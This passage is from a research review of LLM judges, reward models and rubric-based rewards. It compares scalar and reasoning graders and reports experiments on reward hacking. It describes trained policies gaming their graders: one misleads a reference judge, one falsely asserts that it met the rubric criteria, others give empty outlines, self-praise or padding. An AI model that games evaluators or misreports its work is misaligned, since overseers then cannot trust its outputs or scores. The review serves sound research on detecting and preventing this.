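| Difficult chat | 59.5% | 71.9% |
| Reasoning problems | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| Average | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning eliminated about a third of the inconsistency, which is useful, but most of it remained. Reasoning also made the model more accurate on unaltered pairs, from 60% to 79% on difficult chat. Some of the added stability may therefore come from recognizing the better answer more clearly, which would still help a developer who wants a robust grader.

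The extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement in accuracy. Combining several verdicts without reasoning used more computation than reasoning did, yet raised accuracy on difficult chat by less than two points. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained only about two points on difficult chat from reasoning. Reasoning also didn't help against every kind of irrelevant information. When the prompt named a supposed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert, the 4-billion-parameter model's consistency on difficult chat fell from 85.7% to 83.7%.

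What the grader has to write also matters. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models compare pairs of summaries that had the same content, but with redundant text added to one summary in each pair. The table shows the range across the models for three prompts.

| Prompt | Increase in verdicts for the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding as a merit |
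|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a brief reason | 4 to 11 points | 30–55% |
| Judge by accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency | 9 to 14 points | 48–70% |
| Write notes with quotations, then score the notes, then give a verdict | 0 to 2 points | 15–26% |

Naming criteria made the models easier to fool, possibly because they could praise the extra text for "completeness". The first two prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so only the third tested a critique that could affect the verdict. The third prompt's success supports having the grader write the evidence first, particularly when it has to quote the text and then score only its notes.

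The third prompt also led the models to call a tie on 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs, and a grader that nearly always calls a tie is hard to sway. This can't fully explain why the third prompt was harder to fool, because the prompt with criteria produced ties on 71% to 84% of them and was the easiest to fool. Still, Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

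Larger models don't all have the same bias to correct. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers, each made up of an answer and an expanded version nearly three times as long. An unbiased grader should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Model | Bias toward the longer answer |
|---|---|
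| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores could be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is large. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers and still had one of the strongest biases, so reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model won't favor padded answers. The models could tell when length was justified. When Soumik cut off part of an answer, all five preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

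Formatting had an even larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of +0.76 toward answers with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content. Two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of these pairs, while four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

Soumik also had the models write a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. This raised Claude's agreement with human preferences by 7.3 points, but the effect on the other four models was not statistically significant. A developer therefore can't assume that a critique will correct a bias, or that a correction designed for one model will suit another. For example, subtracting points for length might improve Llama's verdicts but would push Claude's further towards short answers.

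## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of grader

The padding tests were static. In 2026, two research groups ran optimization tests, training policies against reasoning judges and against scalar graders, which give a score or verdict immediately. One group found that training against reasoning judges produced much better policies, and the other usually found the reverse. Both measured success by another AI model's judgments, which makes the results harder to interpret.

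### Copying a stronger judge's reasoning

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, as their reference judge. It scored about 164,000 answers to many kinds of requests. Scalar graders with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce these scores. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce both the reference judge's reasoning and its scores, a method called distillation. They were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. The policies were three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

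Most policies trained against scalar graders eventually received the top score of 9 from their own grader while the reference judge's scores for them fell, as in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. With a larger grader, the reference judge's scores usually peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the largest. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't help at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

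Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges got much higher scores from the reference judge. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. To find out why, the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it had learned a consistent way of misleading the judge about the quality of its answers. The trick still worked after they rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to counter it.

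The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's output with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6%, and of 28 other models, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher. Someone who saw only the ranking would have thought that a small model had become an excellent writer. On the benchmark's other section, which includes difficult software and math problems, the policy scored 39.1%.

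Liu and colleagues also varied the judges to find out what made the difference. For some of these judges, the table shows how closely they agreed with the reference judge on ordinary outputs (Krippendorff's alpha) and how the reference judge scored the policies trained against them.

| Judge | Agreement | Resulting policies |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 14B | .88 | Hacked the grader |
| Scalar, 14B, with rubrics | .90 | Hacked the grader |
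| Reasoning, 4B, distilled | .86 | Very high scores |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled | .89 | Very high scores |
| Reasoning, 4B, not distilled | .85 | Hacked the grader |
| Reasoning, 8B, not distilled | .86 | Hacked the grader |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled from medium-length reasoning | .86 | Between the results for short and long reasoning |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled from short reasoning | .80 | Hacked the grader |

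The scalar grader with rubrics had the highest agreement with the reference judge in the table, yet policies trained against it still hacked it. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than .01 in agreement, but training against them produced opposite results. Someone choosing a grader by its agreement could hardly have predicted either result.

The reference judge wrote the rubrics for each request before there was an answer to grade, so they could list what a good answer needs but couldn't show how the judge would assess a particular answer. Distillation did show this, which may be why it helped more.

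Judges that reasoned still failed if they were not distilled or if their reasoning was short, averaging 43 tokens compared with 982 for the most successful judge. A distilled judge with 1.7 billion parameters did better than a scalar grader of the same size, but policies trained against the distilled judge eventually got worse too.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 8B judges that choose the better of two answers, and again only training against the reasoning judge led to high scores from the reference judge. That policy scored 90.8% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard and 86.2% on the other section, also by misleading GPT-4.1. The trick was therefore not specific to one training run or scoring format.

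### The opposite result for stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories. Their data came from Reddit, where people post stories in response to a shared prompt and other users vote on them. They fine-tuned a reference judge with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two stories had more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs. Unlike gpt-oss-120b in the other study, it outputs its verdict without reasoning.

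The reference judge then labeled other pairs of stories, and the researchers trained smaller graders on its verdicts. They trained the scalar graders to reproduce the verdict directly. For the reasoning judges they used reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct verdict but providing no reasoning to copy. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

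During its training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the grader picked the better one. The reference judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

The table compares the highest rating of the policy trained against each scalar grader with that of the policy trained against a reasoning judge of the same size. The last column follows from the Elo formula.

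| Policy size | Grader size | Lead with a scalar grader | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

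The scalar grader's policy did better in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. The average lead was 107 when Raychev and colleagues averaged each policy's five best ratings instead of using its single best. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals reflect only which comparisons were sampled. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the gaps might change or disappear in a second run.

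The policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more points from their peak to the end of training, 130 on average compared with 60 for policies trained against scalar graders. When the judge and the policy both had 4 billion parameters, training showed the usual sign of reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, the reasoning judge's ratings of its policy kept rising while the reference judge's ratings fell by about 300 points.

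The policies trained with scalar graders may have declined less partly because several of them, including the best one, peaked within the last 40 of about 460 training steps and had little time to decline.

Training a reasoning judge for longer could make it more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One 4B judge was right on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but training against the step-250 version produced the better policy.

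The grader's size mattered about as much as its type. In a rough fit to the results, doubling the size was associated with a gain of 136 points for scalar graders and 116 for reasoning judges. Reasoning also takes more compute per verdict, so a developer with a fixed compute budget might do better with a larger scalar grader. However, policies hacked Liu and colleagues' 14B scalar grader, which is evidence against relying on size alone.

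### How good were the winning stories?

A high rating from the reference judge did not guarantee a good collection of stories. When policy and grader both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the scalar grader began 94% of its stories with the same line at its peak. The reference judge still rated that policy 135 points above its rival.

A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others open the same way. Automated essay scorers have the same problem with memorized templates. Training may even preserve the repetition, because an opening line shared by both stories in a pair can't affect which one wins.

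The researchers also had a different AI judge, Qwen3 235B, compare the two policies' peak outputs in two of the settings. It chose the scalar grader's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%), so the result doesn't establish which policy writes better stories.

The reference judge's ratings in those two settings imply that the scalar grader's policy should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons, so by the second judge's standards the advantage was probably much smaller, if it existed at all. The second judge is hardly neutral either, since it had different instructions and belonged to the same family of models as the others.

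### Why the results differ

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Requests of many kinds | Short stories |
| Reference judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it scores | A 32B model fine-tuned on Reddit votes, which gives only a verdict |
| Training of reasoning judges | Copying the reference judge's reasoning, then rewards for accurate scores | Rewards for correct verdicts |
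| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1.2 million graded outputs | About 460 steps, with roughly 180,000 stories |
| More accurate on fixed texts | Reasoning judges, at most sizes | Reasoning judges |
| Better-rated policies | From distilled reasoning judges with 4B or 8B parameters | From scalar graders, in 7 of 8 settings |
| Problem with highly rated outputs | They misled the reference judge | In one setting, 94% began with the same line |
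| Human graders as the final reference | No | No |

The two studies conflict much less when we compare judges with similar training. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges learned only from verdicts, as did the undistilled judges in the other study, and policies hacked both. Both studies therefore suggest that reasoning offers little protection against hacking if the judge's training rewards only the final answer.

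Raychev and colleagues tried distilling the reasoning of an ordinary 32B model into a 4B judge. They could not have used their reference judge's reasoning, because it doesn't write any. The distilled judge was right on only 64.7% of fixed pairs, compared with 83.2% for one trained on verdicts by reinforcement learning, so they didn't use it to train policies.

The choice of reference judge may explain more. In each study, the graders most similar to the reference judge did best. Reasoning judges that had copied a reasoning model did best when that model was the reference judge, and scalar graders did best when the reference judge was also scalar.

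A simple model shows why similarity could matter. Suppose that an output's score is the sum of its real quality $q$ and some undeserved credit. Both judges give the undeserved credit $s$, and only the training grader gives $p$:

$$\text{training grader} = q + s + p, \qquad \text{reference judge} = q + s$$

If a policy exploits $p$, the errors that only the training grader makes, only that grader's score rises, and the researchers see reward hacking. If the policy exploits $s$, the errors that the training grader shares with the reference judge, both scores rise and the policy appears to have improved. Making the training grader more like the reference judge reduces $p$ but not $s$, so the grader will look harder to exploit even if policies can exploit it just as easily.

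Liu and colleagues found direct evidence of such a shared weakness when they read the outputs. For the story experiment, Raychev and colleagues suggest that the scalar graders and the reference judge might share preferences from their original training, but they did not test this.

The length of training could also have affected the results. In the study by Liu and colleagues, policies trained against reasoning judges made most of their gains after step 700. If the researchers had stopped at step 460, they would have missed both the high scores and the deception behind them. In the story experiment, more training might have caused the policies trained against scalar graders to collapse. The two studies used different algorithms and batch sizes, so their steps aren't directly comparable, but the policies in Liu and colleagues' study received several times as many grades.

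The difference in task seems less important. Explicit reasoning made judges more accurate on stories too, though it might help more with checking whether an answer follows instructions. The scalar graders' advantage in training therefore needs another explanation. Another creative-writing experiment favored the generative grader. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a policy trained against a scalar reward model wrote responses 45% longer than one trained against a generative reward model, with about seven times as much unnecessary explanation or self-praise. The policies also used different training algorithms, so the grader may not account for the whole difference.

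None of these experiments isolates the effect of writing a critique. Liu and colleagues' distilled judges learned from the reference judge's reasoning, which contains far more information than a score. In the story experiment, the two kinds of grader differed in training method. The judges in both studies also wrote reasoning for their own use, and the prompt in the first study told them to give no explanation with the score. A cleaner test would train two policies against the same distilled judge, letting it reason before scoring in one case and making it score immediately in the other.

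Human graders would be a better final reference, although people can be fooled too. Using them is expensive but feasible. For LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations*, researchers trained language models against several reward models and then had people compare the resulting models. A study that did the same with scalar graders and reasoning judges would show whether either kind trains models that people prefer.

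### What accuracy on fixed texts can predict

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found another case where a grader's accuracy didn't predict the result of training. It compared Qwen3 14B with a 32B grader trained with the method from *Reward Reasoning Model*. Both graders write an assessment before their verdict, and their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Each was used to train a copy of the same policy, and rewards rose steadily in both runs. But the policy trained with Qwen3 14B improved on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with the 32B grader got much worse.

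The graders differed more in their reasons. On one benchmark, 59% of the 32B grader's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3 14B. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the grader correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because that answer has bullet points.

Lai and colleagues then trained graders that earned a reward only if the verdict was right and the reasons matched those of a stronger model. Policies trained against the 14B grader averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 when the grader's reward depended only on the verdict. The starting policy had scored 53.9.

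Across the graders in the study, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only .22 to .38, depending on the benchmark, with the performance of the policies trained against them. The share of verdicts that were right and had sound reasons had a correlation of .92 to .96 with that performance. These correlations come from a handful of graders, several of them versions of the same model, so the true values could be quite different. Still, checking a grader's reasons seems a promising way to predict how well it will work in training.

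The benchmarks are also a concern. The policy trained against the best grader scored slightly lower than the starting policy on all five benchmarks for math, science, coding and following precise instructions. Its improvement came entirely from three benchmarks of general ability. On one of these, Arena-Hard, its score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. Liu and colleagues' misleading outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard. Nothing suggests that this policy used the same trick, but a higher score there is weak evidence that its answers were better.

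*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a similar experiment, with the same caveat. Its researchers trained two graders the same way, except that one was also rewarded for giving the reasons human experts had given. Training against that grader raised the policy's score on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard from 41.1% to 69.1%, while training against the other raised it to 62.0%.

Training on verdicts alone also made the graders' reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding a reward for good reasons cut that share to almost zero. A similar problem may have affected Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, which could explain why they became more accurate but less useful. Rewarding only the reasons didn't work, because the grader then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

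These two experiments compare graders that give better reasons with graders that give worse ones, so they are evidence that the quality of a critique matters. Neither experiment compares these graders with one that gives no reasons.

The texts a developer uses to measure accuracy also matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on a public benchmark was a much worse guide to policy quality than accuracy on prompts like those used in training. Reward models that were more accurate on the benchmark tended to train worse policies. But testing on similar prompts is not always enough. Liu and colleagues drew their test and training prompts from the same collection, and agreement still failed to predict which graders the policies would hack. The test answers came from other models, and no fixed set of answers could include what a policy would later learn to write.

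Accuracy is more informative when graders differ a lot. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school math problems against scalar graders that judged whether a solution was correct without seeing the right answer. A program could check every solution, so the experiment didn't depend on a reference judge.

Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, none of the policies became detectably better at solving new problems, but the judges accepted more and more wrong solutions. One judge approved 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91% after, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. When the larger policy was rewarded based on the true answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points, so it could have learned more from a better grader. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even when trained on the true answers.

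Many of the wrong solutions were convincing. The strongest judge accepted one in which every step was correct except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones at the start generally accepted fewer wrong ones by the end, with a correlation of −.69. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of all wrong solutions, up from about a fifth, while the other judges accepted 76% to 99%. The judges in this experiment ranged from mediocre to good, whereas the graders that Lai and colleagues compared were almost equally accurate. A developer can reasonably use accuracy to reject poor graders, but must train a policy against the good ones to choose among them.

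### Correcting the grader during training

AI companies have run into the same limits of testing in advance. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax on one of its models, describes generative reward models that preferred longer answers even when shorter ones might have been better. Before training the policy, the company tried to fix this by giving the graders training data with a wider range of lengths, adding examples designed to expose their weaknesses, and changing their architecture. These fixes often failed once training began.

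MiniMax then made monitoring its main defense. During training, it checked whether the policy's answers were getting longer without completing more tasks or reasoning more deeply. When that happened, it immediately recalibrated the grader. It also limited the effect of extreme rewards, so an unusually long answer could gain less.

This account comes from one company, which gives no figures on how often the problem occurred or how well the new approach worked. But it fits the proof by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues that tests on fixed texts can't reliably show whether a bias correction will work in training. The company also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure of its own first attempts.

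Monitoring also has a weakness, since developers have to know what to look for. A check on length would not have caught the repeated opening line in the story experiment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a more general approach, in which a large language model looks for signs of reward hacking while a policy trains on creative writing or clinical counseling. That model could detect a repeated opening if it read many outputs together. It might still miss a trick that works on language models in general, just as gpt-oss-120b missed one even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to describe the pattern.

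## Rubric-based rewards and how models exploit them

Developers can also give a judge a list of criteria and compute the reward from its verdicts, much as in analytic essay scoring. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports suggesting that several production models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, are trained with such criteria. This reward is easier to inspect than a single score because developers can see which criteria earned an answer credit, but policies have still learned to exploit it.

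### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each prompt has its own rubric, which a language model often writes. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if it describes something an answer should avoid. A judge reads the answer and marks each criterion as met ($g_k = 1$) or unmet ($g_k = 0$). In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is

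$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Each rubric item has a weight, which an answer earns by including something desirable or avoiding something undesirable. The reward is the fraction of the total weight that the answer earns.

Suppose someone who takes blood-pressure medication asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The policy answers that ibuprofen isn't ideal for people with blood pressure issues and that the user should ask a pharmacist. The table shows how two judges might apply an invented rubric.

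| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood-pressure drugs | 4 | Unmet | Met |
| Names acetaminophen as an alternative | 3 | Unmet | Unmet |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | Met | Met |
| Gives an invented dosage | −1 | Unmet | Unmet |
| **Reward** | | **0.3** | **0.7** |

The lenient judge marks the first criterion as met because the answer mentions ibuprofen and blood pressure together. A strict reader would not, since the answer states neither effect. If the policy explained both effects properly, the lenient judge would still give the answer 0.7, so the reward does not train the policy to explain them.

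### Credit that stronger judges refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much undeserved credit policies earn. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one in others. The policy learned from the rewards alone, without access to the rubrics. Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results.

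Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three reference judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Most of the new credit the weak judge gave was eventually undeserved by this standard. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem was not limited to small models.

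A rising share of false credit doesn't necessarily mean that the policy was earning more of it. A policy might at first earn 61 deserved credits and 39 false ones. If it then ran out of real improvements and earned only 21 deserved credits, the same 39 false ones would make up 65% of the total. But an outside benchmark suggests that the weak judge's medical policy did get worse. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, that policy's score rose from .214 to .293 by step 200, then slipped to .277 by step 450. The strong judge's policy reached .319 and stayed close to it.

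Both training judges wrote a short explanation for each criterion before marking it. The weak judge still made mistakes, and the experiment can't show whether explaining first reduced them, because no judge marked without explaining.

The reference judges can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers that human experts had graded, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the reference judges did. Some of the credit that the reference judges rejected may therefore have been deserved.

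The researchers had language models sort 53,447 cases of rejected credit by the kind of error. In terms of the ibuprofen example, the three kinds are:

- **Accepting part of a criterion (36%).** The answer says that ibuprofen raises blood pressure but not that it weakens some drugs, and the judge accepts it anyway.
- **Filling in what the answer leaves out (35%).** The answer says that ibuprofen isn't ideal, and the judge supplies the reason itself.
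- **Matching too loosely (29%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or any mention of the topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges and throughout training. A developer could therefore have found all three kinds in the untrained model's answers, but could not have told from those answers how common they would become.

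Using three leading models to check every policy is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores. The training judge's reward could not have been used to decide when to stop, because it kept rising until the end or nearly the end.

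This check also showed that training with the weak judge improved the medical policy only a little. The reference judges gave the untrained model about .25 when it answered normally and .75 when it could see the rubric. After training, the policy never scored above .38 without the rubric.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A better judge can't correct for a quality that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference judges compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. The reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

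| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as particular facts, disclaimers and a clear style, and less than 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't anticipate every false or pointless thing a policy might add.

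The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As answers to a prompt met more of the criteria about what to include, they also made more false claims, because they made more claims overall and about the same share were false.

However, the judges without the rubric were in effect using a different rubric, which penalized what the training had encouraged. They were instructed to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, accurate one. Doctors or patients might not have preferred the untrained model as often as these judges did. But they would hardly welcome a drop in factual correctness, which the training rubrics did least to prevent.

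The strong judge did reduce the damage. With the weak judge, overall quality fell more than twice as much in medicine and about five times as much in science.

### Planting a bias and waiting for the policy to find it

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance what the judge overrates, so it is hard to say when a policy discovers it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

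$$R = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The clean score comes from a judge without the planted bias. If the reward rises while the clean score stalls or falls, the policy has probably found the feature.

The researchers tried four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format) on two tasks, following instructions and giving health advice. A 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never learned to add blessings when following instructions or to use the set format for health advice. The researchers suspect these behaviors were too rare in those tasks for the policy to come across them.

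A policy found a bias sooner if the feature tended to appear in good answers anyway. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. On the instruction task, the results were:

| Feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
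| Set format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The health task had the same pattern. Training that rewards good answers also reinforces any feature that usually comes with them, so the policy produces that feature more often and receives the bonus. Essay scorers learn to overrate length for a similar reason. With only six cases of hacking, though, the relationship could be weaker than it looks.

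A policy's abilities also affected how fast it exploited a bias after finding it. When asked directly, the model produced the set format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. Hacking spread more slowly with the format than with any other feature.

The policy that learned self-praise on the health task scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a policy trained without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise on the instruction-following task scored slightly higher than the one trained without a bias.

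A bonus of 0.5 is large on a scale where the researchers counted a clean score above 0.5 as success. Natural biases are probably smaller and mixed together, so policies may take longer to find them.

### Answers that claim to have met the criteria

Self-praise can also raise a model's score when nobody has deliberately set up a reward for it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learned to claim it had met the criteria. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete and factual, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's answer that included actual formulas.

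By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. The researchers had the same judge regrade them, telling it to ignore such claims and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all the drop came from the judge's new verdicts. Checking that the quotations were genuine and had real content lowered the average by only another 0.02.

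During training, the judge had returned only true or false for each criterion. It could evidently detect missing content when it had to look for evidence, which supports making judges quote the text before they give credit. However, the new instructions also warned the judge about this trick, so the quotation requirement may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers didn't train a policy against the stricter judge, and such a policy might have learned to exploit a different weakness.

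The high scores also made it harder for training to correct the policy. For 41% of the prompts, the rubric gave full marks to all eight of the policy's answers. Since training compares answers to the same prompt, the rubric did not reward a real answer more than an empty claim in these cases.

The policy may have learned the habit before reinforcement learning, when it was trained to imitate a larger model's answers. The larger model was given the rubric and instructed to maximize the score, and some of its answers may have contained claims of compliance.

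In another run, the researchers dropped the instruction to maximize the score, and the policy learned a different trick, which was to outline answers instead of giving them. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote that one should provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, but it did neither, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30.

A third policy learned from the same larger model by writing its own answers, while the larger model, which was given the rubric, supplied the probabilities for each next word. After reinforcement learning with the same judge, only 1.7% of its answers contained the suspicious phrases, and stricter grading lowered its average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Because the judge had the same weakness in both cases, whether a policy exploits a weakness depends partly on what it already tends to write.

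### Scoring different criteria at each step

If the rubric never changes, a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns that criterion's reward every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step to try to make such shortcuts less reliable. The algorithm scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. On average, dropping criteria doesn't change which answers have the advantage, but it adds noise, especially for answers that are ahead because of a single criterion.

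The researchers trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, score the policies' answers on separate benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria left out | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
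| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised late scores by up to 7 points in science and, with a smaller policy, up to 3 points in medicine. But it only reduced the decline. In science, the policy's score fell 16 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 without it. The peaks differed much less than the late scores, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout. Each setting had only one run, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

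Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group worked better at every model size.

The researchers also tested the opposite approach, which gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish the policy's current answers. In medicine, this gave a late score of 27.0, lower than with no change, possibly because it puts the most pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

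### Evidence in favor of rubrics

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang et al., 2025) provides the most favorable result for rubrics. In its method, Auto-Rubric, a language model looks at pairs of answers and writes criteria that explain why people preferred one of them. The method then keeps a varied set of criteria with little overlap. From 70 pairs, it produced a general rubric with five themes.

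A judge used this rubric to choose the better answer in many other pairs, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to favor the winners. The table compares this policy with others trained on labels from Skywork, a scalar reward model, and from RLCF, an earlier method that uses a checklist for each prompt. Arena-Hard reports a raw win rate and one statistically adjusted for style, such as length and formatting.

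| Source of the labels | Raw | Adjusted for style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.3% | 42.8% | −8.5 |
| Skywork | 55.1% | 50.3% | −4.8 |
| RLCF | 54.6% | 48.4% | −6.2 |
| Auto-Rubric | 54.2% | 57.0% | +2.8 |

The last column compares two ways of scoring the same policy, not its quality before and after training. The adjustment raised the score of the policy trained with Auto-Rubric and lowered the scores of the others, which suggests that the Auto-Rubric policy's wins depended less on style. This fits the rubric, which explicitly rewards clarity and conciseness.

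The RLCF result is a reason for caution, because its policy also learned from explicit criteria but lost more from the adjustment than Skywork's did. The content of the criteria may matter more than having them. Xie and colleagues also took every row except their own from another paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

The policy also learned from a fixed set of labels. The rubric judge never graded new answers from the policy, so training could not search for the judge's weaknesses. The result is good evidence that the labels were less biased towards style, but it provides little evidence about how the judge would perform if a policy were trained to maximize its scores.

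Who writes the rubric also makes a large difference. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Scalar reward models picked the better answer only 47% to 50% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of three language models as judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric the judge wrote | Rubric people wrote |
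|---|---|---|---|
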